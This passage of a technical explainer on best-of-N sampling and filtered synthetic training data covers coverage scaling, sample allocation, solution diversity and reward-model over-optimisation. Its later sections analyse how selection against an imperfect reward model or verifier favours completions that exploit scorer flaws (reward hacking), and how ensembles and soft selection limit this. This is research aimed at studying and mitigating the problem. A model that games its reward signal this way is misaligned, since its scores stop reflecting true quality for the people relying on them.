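| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% at N = 1 | 7.1% at N = 10,000 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% at N = 1 | 0% at N = 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 15.9% at N = 1 | 56% at N = 250 |

In the first row, the unsolved share falls by a factor of 11 while N grows by a factor of 100. That corresponds to an α of about 0.52, so halving the unsolved share took nearly four times as many samples. The estimate is rough because the test used 128 problems and only two remained unsolved at the end. Pythia-160M's 57% probably includes many lucky guesses, since the check covered only the final answer.

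Brown and colleagues also found that coverage curves for models of one family had about the same shape, with stronger models' curves shifted towards smaller N. This suggests that a better source policy needs fewer samples to reach a given coverage, but gains no more from multiplying N. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the same type of curve to a set of Python problems and finds a steeper slope for models with more training compute. If that holds more widely, better source policies also gain more from extra samples.

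*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts coverage at 10,000 draws from dozens to hundreds of draws per problem, with extra draws spent on the problems that have the fewest successes so far. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that such predictions require assumptions about how difficulty varies across problems, even when the number of problems is unlimited. For example, one draw per problem gives the same results whether the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem or always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Coverage at two draws is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second.

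Estimating coverage at a smaller N is much safer than extrapolating to a larger one. If 2 of 192 samples for a prompt are correct, the chance that a random subset of 16 contains neither is (176 · 175) / (192 · 191), or 84%, so coverage at N = 16 is about 16%. A developer can therefore draw many samples for a small set of prompts and use the results to choose N for the rest.

### The quality of the best completion

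When quality is a matter of degree, the relevant quantity is m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. A short argument shows how slowly it grows. For any positive t, exp(t · maximum) is at most the sum of exp(t · x) over the N draws, and each term in that sum has an average of exp(t²/2). Taking averages and then logarithms gives

m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). This is an upper bound. The true values are noticeably lower for practical N but follow the same pattern.

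| N | m(N) | Added by the last doubling | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 2.88 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.23 | 3.33 |

Each doubling of the number of samples per prompt requires as many new draws as all the previous ones combined, and adds a smaller gain than the doubling before it. A developer would need nearly 3,000 draws to get twice the gain of 16.

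The growth is also slow for rewards that aren't normally distributed, as long as their range is limited. Dong and colleagues show that if a reward's values span a range B, the best of N samples exceeds the average by at most B · √(ln N / 2). They took this as a reason to train in rounds, since a few completions from an improved model can be worth more than many from the original one.

### RAFT's experiments with N and temperature

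Dong and colleagues tested 8, 16 and 32 samples per prompt at temperature 0.85, starting from a model with a mean reward of 0.772. The final reward was 2.180 with 8 samples, 2.251 with 16 and 2.329 with 32. Eight samples produced about 90% of the improvement that 32 did.

Raising N from 8 to 32 also added only a modest amount of training time, from 5 hours to about 7 (both at temperature 1.0), because the larger N converged in 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18. At 2,048 prompts per round, training generated roughly 270,000 completions at N = 8 and 720,000 at N = 32.

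A higher temperature lowers the reward of the best completion, and the next table shows how much of that drop remains after training. Its last column gives the number of distinct two-word sequences in the trained model's test responses.

| Temperature | N | Best-of-N reward of the starting model | Final reward | Two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 109,373 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 112,235 |
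| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 117,588 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 123,576 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the starting model's best-of-8 reward by 0.93 but lowered the final reward by only 0.055. Drawing 32 samples instead of 8 at temperature 1.0 raised the best-of-N reward by 0.95 and the final reward by 0.15. So the reward of the first filtered set poorly predicts how much the finished model will improve. The last row has both a higher reward and more variety than any row with eight samples, which is the main evidence for combining a high temperature with a larger N.

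These rewards come from the same reward model that selected the data. As a separate check, seven people compared responses from the N = 32 and N = 8 models (both at temperature 1.0) on 100 prompts. They preferred N = 32 on 40 prompts and N = 8 on 24, with 36 ties, but a gap this size could be chance.

### The source policy as a limit

Drawing more samples per prompt is not a practical way to make up for a source policy that is much too weak. Suppose one policy's completions are on average 1.5 standard deviations worse than another's, with the same spread. The weaker policy needs over 100 samples per prompt to match the best of 4 from the stronger one, and about 1,100 to match the best of 16.

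RAFT's distillation test shows the effect in training. GPT-Neo-2.7B gained more reward from LLaMA-7B's filtered completions than from its own. Its responses were also more varied, with about 116,000 two-word sequences instead of 105,000, though they were slightly longer too. LLaMA-7B's data helped GPT-Neo considerably, but GPT-Neo's final reward was only 0.739, far below the 2.329 that LLaMA-7B itself reached with the same N and temperature it used as a teacher.

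### Finding different good completions

Drawing more samples can also produce more ways of solving the same problem. Suppose a prompt has five good approaches, which the source policy uses with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and the other 15% of completions are wrong. An approach with probability q appears at least once in N draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The sum of these probabilities over the five approaches is the expected number of different good approaches in N draws.

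| N | Distinct good approaches found | Kept by best-of-N selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 64 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 256 | 4.9 | 1 |

With 16 draws per prompt, best-of-N selection discards more than two good approaches on average. These approaches may still appear elsewhere in the dataset if it selects them for similar prompts. But if the reward model tends to score one approach slightly higher, best-of-N selects that approach more consistently as N grows. Dong and colleagues' diversity measures can't detect the loss of alternatives within a prompt, because they pool the responses to all the test prompts.

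The simplest remedy is to keep several completions per prompt. Under the normal model, the best of 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, whereas the top four of 16 average only 1.20. Keeping the top four of 64 raises that average to about 1.9 but requires four times as many samples. If the top four all use the same approach, however, the developer gets near-duplicates despite the extra sampling.

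In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and discarded those with a wrong answer or calculation. To remove duplicates, they extracted the list of equations from each remaining solution and kept one solution per distinct list. Lists with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct.

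| N | Distinct solutions per question, LLaMA-7B | Distinct solutions per question, LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

At N = 100, the 7B model produced 53 correct solutions per question but only about five distinct ones. Doubling N from 50 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions by a third. The counts evidently include the human-written solution, since a single draw can't produce more than one solution.

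Training on the deduplicated data increased LLaMA-7B's test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Training with all the duplicates took much longer and gave similar accuracy, with the deduplicated set better for three of the four models. Repeated correct solutions therefore seem to add little, and the number of distinct solutions is a better measure of the dataset's size than the number of examples.

Exact matching on equations works only for tasks that have equations. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) mentions selection by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. It works on any text and also separates solutions that are nearly but not exactly the same. However, two solutions can have the same reasoning even when their wording is very different.

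Raising the temperature increases variety at the sampling stage instead. Yuan and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-33B, which had fitted the training questions so closely that 89 of its 100 solutions were correct but few were distinct. Going from temperature 0.7 to 1.0 reduced the number of correct solutions to 82 but raised the average number of distinct ones from 2.78 to 4.77, still fewer than the 7B model found at 0.7.

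Combining samples from several models had the largest effect. Yuan and colleagues pooled 100 draws from each of four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which gave 12.84 distinct solutions per question. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% after training on the pooled set, compared with 41.7% after training on its own completions. Part of this gain comes from having 400 draws instead of 100. But if the number of distinct solutions from the 7B model had kept growing by a third with each doubling, 400 draws would have given only about nine per question, so combining models probably also contributed.

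Unlike the other remedies, the method in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses samples that a verifier would normally discard. It builds training examples that contain selected incorrect attempts, a prompt to reflect, and then a correct solution. Examples are longer for problems on which the source policy makes frequent and varied errors. If the errors are uninformative, the example is an ordinary correct solution. Deng and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, especially on difficult problems.

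### Why equal sampling favours easy prompts

If a developer draws N completions for every prompt and keeps all the correct ones, a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p contributes N·p examples on average. At N = 16, a prompt with p = 80% contributes an average of 12.8 examples and a prompt with p = 5% contributes 0.8. Raising N increases both numbers but leaves their ratio at 16 to 1.

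*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a public dataset of synthetic solutions. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set but only 10.5% of the synthetic solutions, and 51.1% of the problems at that level had no synthetic solution.

Capping the number of solutions per prompt limits the contribution of easy prompts but doesn't help prompts with no correct completion, which need more draws. A developer can either set a target number of correct completions for each prompt or allocate a fixed number of draws to the prompts where they help most.

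### Sampling until each prompt has enough

DART-Math takes the first approach. In its simpler version, the source policy samples solutions to each problem until it has 40 correct ones or reaches a cap on the number of draws. A problem the policy solves 50% of the time needs about 80 draws, and one it solves 1% of the time needs about 4,000.

The other version gives harder problems more solutions. Tong and colleagues first draw a batch of completions for each problem and measure the share that fail. They then set a target number of correct solutions proportional to that failure rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. The source policy samples until it reaches the target or the cap. Completions from the first batch count towards the target, so measuring difficulty adds little sampling.

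The comparison used datasets of about 590,000 examples each, all generated by the same 7-billion-parameter source policy. The figures are average accuracies across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Trained model | Equal draws per problem | Equal number of correct solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
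| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gained about 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger models gained about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. If so, new problems would help those models more than new solutions. In a separate test, the researchers used equal sampling but guaranteed one solution for every hard problem. This barely improved results on competition mathematics, so hard problems seem to need several solutions each.

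The datasets are equal in size but took different amounts of sampling to build. With a cap of 2,048 draws per problem, over 90% of problems reached the target of 40 solutions, which took about 5 million completions in total. Reaching 90% in the version that favours hard problems took a cap of at least 8,000 and over 15 million completions. Tong and colleagues went past 95% and drew about 150 million completions in all, which took around 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have taken much less computing without much effect on the results. Stopping earlier also leaves out some of the prompts on which false positives make up the largest share of accepted completions.

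### Dividing a fixed number of draws

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, take the second approach. Training adjusts a model along a gradient, the direction that most reduces the loss, and a small number of accepted completions gives a noisy estimate of it. For prompt i, let nᵢ be the number of draws, pᵢ the acceptance rate and Gᵢ the typical size of the gradient from an accepted completion. The noise from that prompt is at most

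Gᵢ² / (pᵢ · nᵢ).

With a fixed total number of draws, the sum of these terms is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ. If the gradients are equally large, a prompt with p = 4% gets four times as many draws as one with p = 64%. With equal sampling, the easy prompt would yield 16 accepted completions for each one from the hard prompt, and this rule reduces that to 4.

On its own, the rule would spend most of the draws on prompts that are hopeless or have a wrong answer key. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that grows as p approaches zero:

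nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √(pᵢ + a / pᵢ^(b−1)),

where a and b are constants that the developer chooses. With a = 0.001 and b = 2, for example, a prompt with p = 3% gets about three times as many draws as one with p = 64%, and a prompt with p = 0.1% gets fewer than either.

The method, GVM-RAFT, first draws a small batch of completions for each prompt to estimate pᵢ and Gᵢ. It then calculates the allocation, draws that many completions for each prompt, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Every ten training steps, it repeats the estimates with the updated model.

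Training with GVM-RAFT took between a quarter and half as many steps as training with an equal allocation of samples across prompts, although the step count leaves out the compute used to generate completions. As with DART-Math, the weaker model gained more. Final accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 36.4% to 39.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only from 49.06% to 49.13% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

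Other rules differ mainly in how strongly they favour hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the number of draws proportional to 1/p, so each prompt has the same expected number of correct completions. One version avoids estimating p by sampling each prompt until it has a set number of correct completions.

If the goal is coverage alone, one more draw after the first N adds (1 − p)^N · p, the probability that the first N draws fail and the next succeeds, where p is the success rate per draw. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) notes this formula. At N = 16, the gain is 0.6 percentage points for a prompt with p = 20%, 2.2 for p = 5% and 0.9 for p = 1%. The gain is largest for prompts with p close to 1/(N + 1) and smaller for easier or harder ones.

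A developer rarely knows p in advance, so they have to use some draws to estimate it. *AdaBoN* (2025) gives an example with two prompts and 50 draws, where the highest possible total reward is 2. Splitting the draws evenly gives an expected reward of 1.72. Drawing a few samples for each prompt first, then dividing the remaining draws according to the results, raises it to 1.87.

With the same budget, adding prompts may help more than drawing more samples per prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for reinforcement learning. For a fixed total number of completions, the bound is lowest with one completion per prompt and as many prompts as possible. This result does not carry over to best-of-N selection, because with one completion there is nothing to select. It is more relevant to verified data, where a single completion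 can pass or fail. Yuan and colleagues likewise expect new questions to help more than new solutions to old ones, though new questions with reliable answers are harder to obtain.

### Many draws from a small model or few from a large one

A completion from a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly nine times as much computation as one of the same length from an 8-billion-parameter model. For a single prompt, nine draws from the small model have higher coverage than one from the large model if

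1 − (1 − p_small)⁹ > p_large.

If the large model succeeds half the time, the small one needs a success rate of about 7.4% to match it. When successes are rare, it needs about one ninth of the large model's rate. The budget does not affect which model is ahead, because changing it multiplies both models' numbers of draws by the same factor.

Brown and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. At equal computation, the small model always had higher coverage on grade-school math, competition math and formal proofs, but the large model was almost always better on competitive programming. The choice therefore depends on the task, and a developer can make it by estimating p for both models on a sample of prompts.

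Higher coverage does not guarantee better training data, and Brown and colleagues did not train on their samples. Yuan and colleagues come closer to comparing training sets generated with equal computation. Drawing 100 completions per question from each of the four smaller models took about as much computation as drawing 100 from LLaMA-33B, and produced 12.84 distinct solutions per question instead of 2.78. Training on its own completions did not improve the 33B model, which scored 54.5% compared with 54.6% before. It reached 57.9% after training on the combined solutions of all five models. Its own completions had added less than one distinct solution per question to that set.

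## When do more samples make the filtered data worse?

When a reward model selects the best of N completions per prompt, raising N past some point may lower their true quality while their average score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it would not happen with a perfect scorer. Verifiers have a related problem, because a larger N brings in more prompts on which almost every accepted completion passed by luck.

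### Which errors cause a decline

Normally distributed noise can't cause over-optimisation by itself, because under the normal model of selection the gain, r · m(N), keeps rising with N whenever r is positive.

Independent errors with a differently shaped distribution can cause a limited decline. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the completion selected at large N is usually the one with the largest error in its favour. Its expected quality then falls back towards the source policy's average. It can't fall below that average, because a better completion is still at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if bad completions in particular get high scores.

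More samples can make the filtered data worse even when very few completions exploit a flaw in the reward model. In an invented example, the reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 75% on ordinary completions. One completion in 200 gets the top score by exploiting a flaw, although its quality is two standard deviations below average.

| N | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Quality gain without the flaw | Quality gain with the flaw |
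|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.66 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 72% | 2.00 | −0.89 |

Quality peaks near N = 20, and by N = 256 the selected completion is worse than a random one. But the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy only from 75% to about 74%, because 1% of random pairs contain such a completion. A developer who checks accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably not notice the flaw.

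Gao and colleagues suggest how such flaws arise. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. When N is large, some completions are then longer than any in the comparisons, and the reward model scores them highly even though the extra length no longer helps.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the number of samples per prompt, N, affects which prompts enter the filtered set. There are no top scores to exploit, and for a single prompt, the share of accepted completions that are wrong doesn't depend on N. Suppose the source policy is right half the time on 90 easy prompts and once in a thousand tries on 10 hard ones. The verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps one accepted completion per prompt. At N = 2, the set contains about 68 easy prompts and usually no hard ones, and 2.5%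 of its completions are wrong. At N = 64, it contains all 90 easy prompts and about seven hard ones, and 9% of its completions are wrong.

When a recipe keeps every accepted completion, each prompt's contribution grows in proportion to N, so the share of wrong completions stays at 2.4% for any N. A larger N is therefore a risk mainly for recipes that cap the number of completions per prompt or keep sampling until hard prompts have enough.

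### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully. They needed far too many labels to collect from human judges, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the higher-scoring completion as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, used each one for best-of-N selection, and scored the selected completions with the gold model.

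The gold score first rose with N and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curves:

gain in true reward = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL.

For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is derived in the next section. The coefficient a is the initial slope, and b determines how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the benefit of selection. Gao and colleagues found the formula containing a and b by trial and error on data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment with N up to 60,000. Its success in that experiment is better evidence than a fit to existing data would be.

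The formula gives the best N directly. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b),

where the gain is a²/(4b). Take the invented values a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 1.5, or a KL divergence of 2.25 nats, which corresponds to N of about 25.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.446 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.450 |
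| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.27 |

The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which here corresponds to an N of about 22,000. The curve is flat near its peak, so small errors in choosing N reduce the gain only slightly.

The best N, however, is extremely sensitive to b. Halving b to 0.1 doubles the best d to 3, which raises the best N from 25 to about 22,000, because N grows exponentially with d². It would be hard to estimate a and b accurately enough to predict the best N, but half the best d always gives three quarters of the maximum gain. With b = 0.1, a developer who stays at N = 25 gets a gain of 0.675 instead of 0.9, with roughly a thousandth of the samples.

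In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model got larger, so selection could be harder before the gold score started to fall. Changing the source policy made much less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The experiments compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that a developer can keep the same N after upgrading the source policy.

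The number of comparisons, M, also mattered. Below the threshold of about 2,000, selection barely raised the gold score. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their internal results contradict this. Above the threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but a and b did not follow a simple formula in M.

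### How the best N depends on the number of comparisons

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula. Their theory concerns a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability u. A policy sees the results of M comparisons and then picks a response that suits the prompt. Its expected gain over the average response is at most

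σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2uM))),

where KL is the policy's divergence from a source policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data, limits the gain.

The proof bounds the gain separately for each. For the KL divergence, it uses a standard inequality about how much an average can change when the distribution changes. For any positive t, a policy at a given divergence can gain at most

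KL/t + t·σ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

The limit set by the data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others, so the expected reward of every other response is the average. A policy can therefore beat the average only by picking a compared response, and about 2uM of those suit the prompt. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ·√(2 ln(1 + 2uM)), by the same reasoning that gives √(2 ln N) as an upper limit for m(N). This limit holds however the reward model is trained, because the argument doesn't involve a reward model.

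Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals the full ranking. Picking the best suitable response then gives a gain of about σ·√(2 · min(KL, ln(u·√(2M)))). For large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the responses ranked by their share of wins, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

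The experiment repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and the trained reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each M, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

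They then fitted straight lines to these peak rewards, using four functions of M as the horizontal axis. The table gives R², the share of the variation each fit explains, for the smallest reward model under best-of-N selection.

| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| With noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the smallest reward model, log M fits almost as well as √(log M) when the labels are noise-free, and slightly better when they are noisy, with about a third of them reversed. For both larger models, √(log M) fits statistically significantly better with noise-free labels.

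The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N selection with exponential tilting, which gives every completion a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The experiment tested only selection, so it's still unknown whether a policy trained on the selected completions would follow the same law.

The fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. In the theory, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. The experiment tested the reward models on new prompts with new responses, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. Reward models generalise, and u represents this only loosely. The experiment also increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the results may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the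 number of comparisons. Three hundred thousand comparisons on a handful of prompts might help far less.

The theory implies that developers should increase N as M grows. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is close to ln N − 1. The useful N is therefore proportional to M under the upper limit, and to √M under the construction that nearly attains that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising N by a factor of 3 to 10.

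The constant of proportionality depends on u, which nobody has measured. Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on about 112,000 comparisons. With that many, the upper limit would support an N of about 600 if u were 1 in 1,000, and about 60 if u were 1 in 10,000. Both exceed 32, the most samples they drew per prompt. Collecting more comparisons also helps little. With u = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 11%, even if N rises to match.

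This advice about N rests mostly on the theory, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs. The theory also predicts that true reward will plateau rather than decline. Its ideal reward model gives each response the expected reward justified by the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons provide little information about it. With this reward model, more selective filtering can never lower true reward. A decline requires a reward model that gives high scores to responses it has little information about.

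### Rare completions with large errors

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses that case without assuming that rewards are normally distributed. It measures a reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the model's score and the true reward over completions sampled from the source policy. Even when ε is small, the reward model can make large errors on rare completions, and a large N makes those completions much more likely to be selected.

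Best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of any completion by at most N, and by nearly N when the completion is rare and has a top score. Suppose the reward model overrates one completion in 1,000 by a full point and scores the rest correctly. Its average squared error is only 0.001. But if those overrated completions get the highest scores, best-of-N selects one of them about 10% of the time at N = 100 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

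The analysis also depends on how well the source policy covers good completions. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, the average ratio of an ideal policy's probability to the source policy's over completions sampled from the ideal policy. C is related to coverage in the sense of pass@k, but differs from it. If the source policy answers correctly with probability p and the ideal policy produces only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions, then C = 1/p.

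With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N selection falls short of the ideal policy by at most

C · L / N + √N · ε,

where L is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. The first term falls with N because a larger group is more likely to contain a good completion. The second rises because a larger group is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The sum is smallest when N is proportional to (C · L / ε)^(2/3). Halving the error therefore justifies only about 60% more samples, apart from the small change in L.

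Even at the best N, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection cannot guarantee a faster rate, but that other ways of using the same samples can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. With an error of 0.01, and again ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the other methods. These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical reward model may do much better.

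Tasks with right and wrong answers are a favourable case because the ratio between the ideal and source policies is 1/p for every correct completion, so the source policy underrepresents them all equally. Best-of-N selection is close to optimal on these tasks when N is about 1/p times a logarithm, which has the same form as the rule that 3/p draws give 95% coverage. A much larger N adds risk with almost no benefit. Tasks with many degrees of quality are unfavourable because the best completions can be far rarer than merely good ones.

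### Does a larger N harm training?

The experiments so far measured the quality of selected completions. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how training on such completions affects a model in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred completion in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For each mathematics problem, the model generated N completions and a verifier checked the final answers. If at least one completion passed and at least one failed, one of each formed a training pair.

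Rao and colleagues argue that false positives become more common among the prompts that enter the filtered data only at larger N. To test this, they drew up to eight responses per problem from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. In the harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed. Three mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group they came from.

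| Checker | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, although the step from 28% to 35% could be. The language-model judges showed the same trend but missed most of the false positives, so a developer who audits data with such a judge could badly underestimate the false-positive rate. The rates are high partly because the grading was strict. The judges were told to fail a correct final answer if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and the mathematicians probably did much the same.

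The effect on the whole dataset is smaller than the last column suggests. In the main experiments with Qwen3-8B, N = 2 gave about 3,400 pairs per round, N = 4 about 6,100 and N = 8 about 10,200. If every added pair came from a hard problem, the share of false positives would rise from 28% to about 38%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a larger N also adds pairs from easy problems on which the model had not made a mistake yet. The test with the mathematicians didn't cover those.

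Larger N doesn't consistently lower accuracy in these results. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. In the second row, every model was trained on the same number of pairs.

| Trained model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 pairs | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
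| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without extended reasoning | 33.7 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 |

Accuracy fell by about a point on Llama-3.1-8B, rose on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and barely changed on Qwen3-8B. Rao and colleagues write that the equal-data comparison shows a regression at N = 16, but their figures are flat. If pairs from larger groups were worse, that comparison should have shown a regression. The decline on Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems more likely to come from the amount of training than from the quality of each pair.

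Their measurement of KL divergence has the same problem. The trained Llama model's divergence from its starting point rose steadily with N, from 0.0031 at N = 2, through 0.0045 and 0.0058, to 0.0071 at N = 16. Rao and colleagues see this as evidence that a large N forces the model to learn unusual completions. But the number of training pairs also rose, from about 5,200 to 16,200, and a model trained on three times as many pairs would probably diverge further whatever the value of N. They didn't report the divergence for the equal-data runs, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

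In a test with deliberately wrong labels, the larger N produced the better model. Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems. With N = 16, the model found a completion that matched the false label in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% for N = 2. After four rounds of training, the N = 16 model scored 19.1%, while the N = 2 model scored 12.7%, well below the original model's 17.9%. The larger N also supplied about four times as many pairs, which more than offset the additional false positives. These appear to be single runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

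Preference pairs also differ from a filtered set because DPO learns from the rejected completions too. Rao and colleagues' own method, PACE, shows how much this can matter. It draws two completions per problem, and if both are wrong, it gives the model one failed attempt and the correct answer and prompts it for a new solution. It keeps the solution only if the model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone. With DPO, PACE reached 22.2% on Llama-3.1-8B in about a fifth of the processing time of N = 16, while ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected solutions, without the rejected attempts, scored 11.0%. Results from preference training therefore do not reliably predict the results of training on filtered data.

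### Limiting the damage during selection

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors differ. Under the normal model, averaging four reward models that each have 75% pairwise accuracy raises accuracy to 85% if their errors are fully independent, but only to 79% if half of the error variance is common to all four. Averaging does not reduce flaws that every model shares, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons. Taking the lowest of the four scores is stricter, since a completion then has to exploit a flaw in every model to win. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one paper they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

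Soft selection gives completions other than the top scorer a chance. In Huang and colleagues' version, a completion's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold λ, and completions below λ get no weight:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β).

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.4, and the algorithm picks the top completion 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time. With β = 0.5, it picks the top one only 48% of the time. β caps each completion's weight, so drawing more samples doesn't keep increasing the influence of rare, overrated completions.

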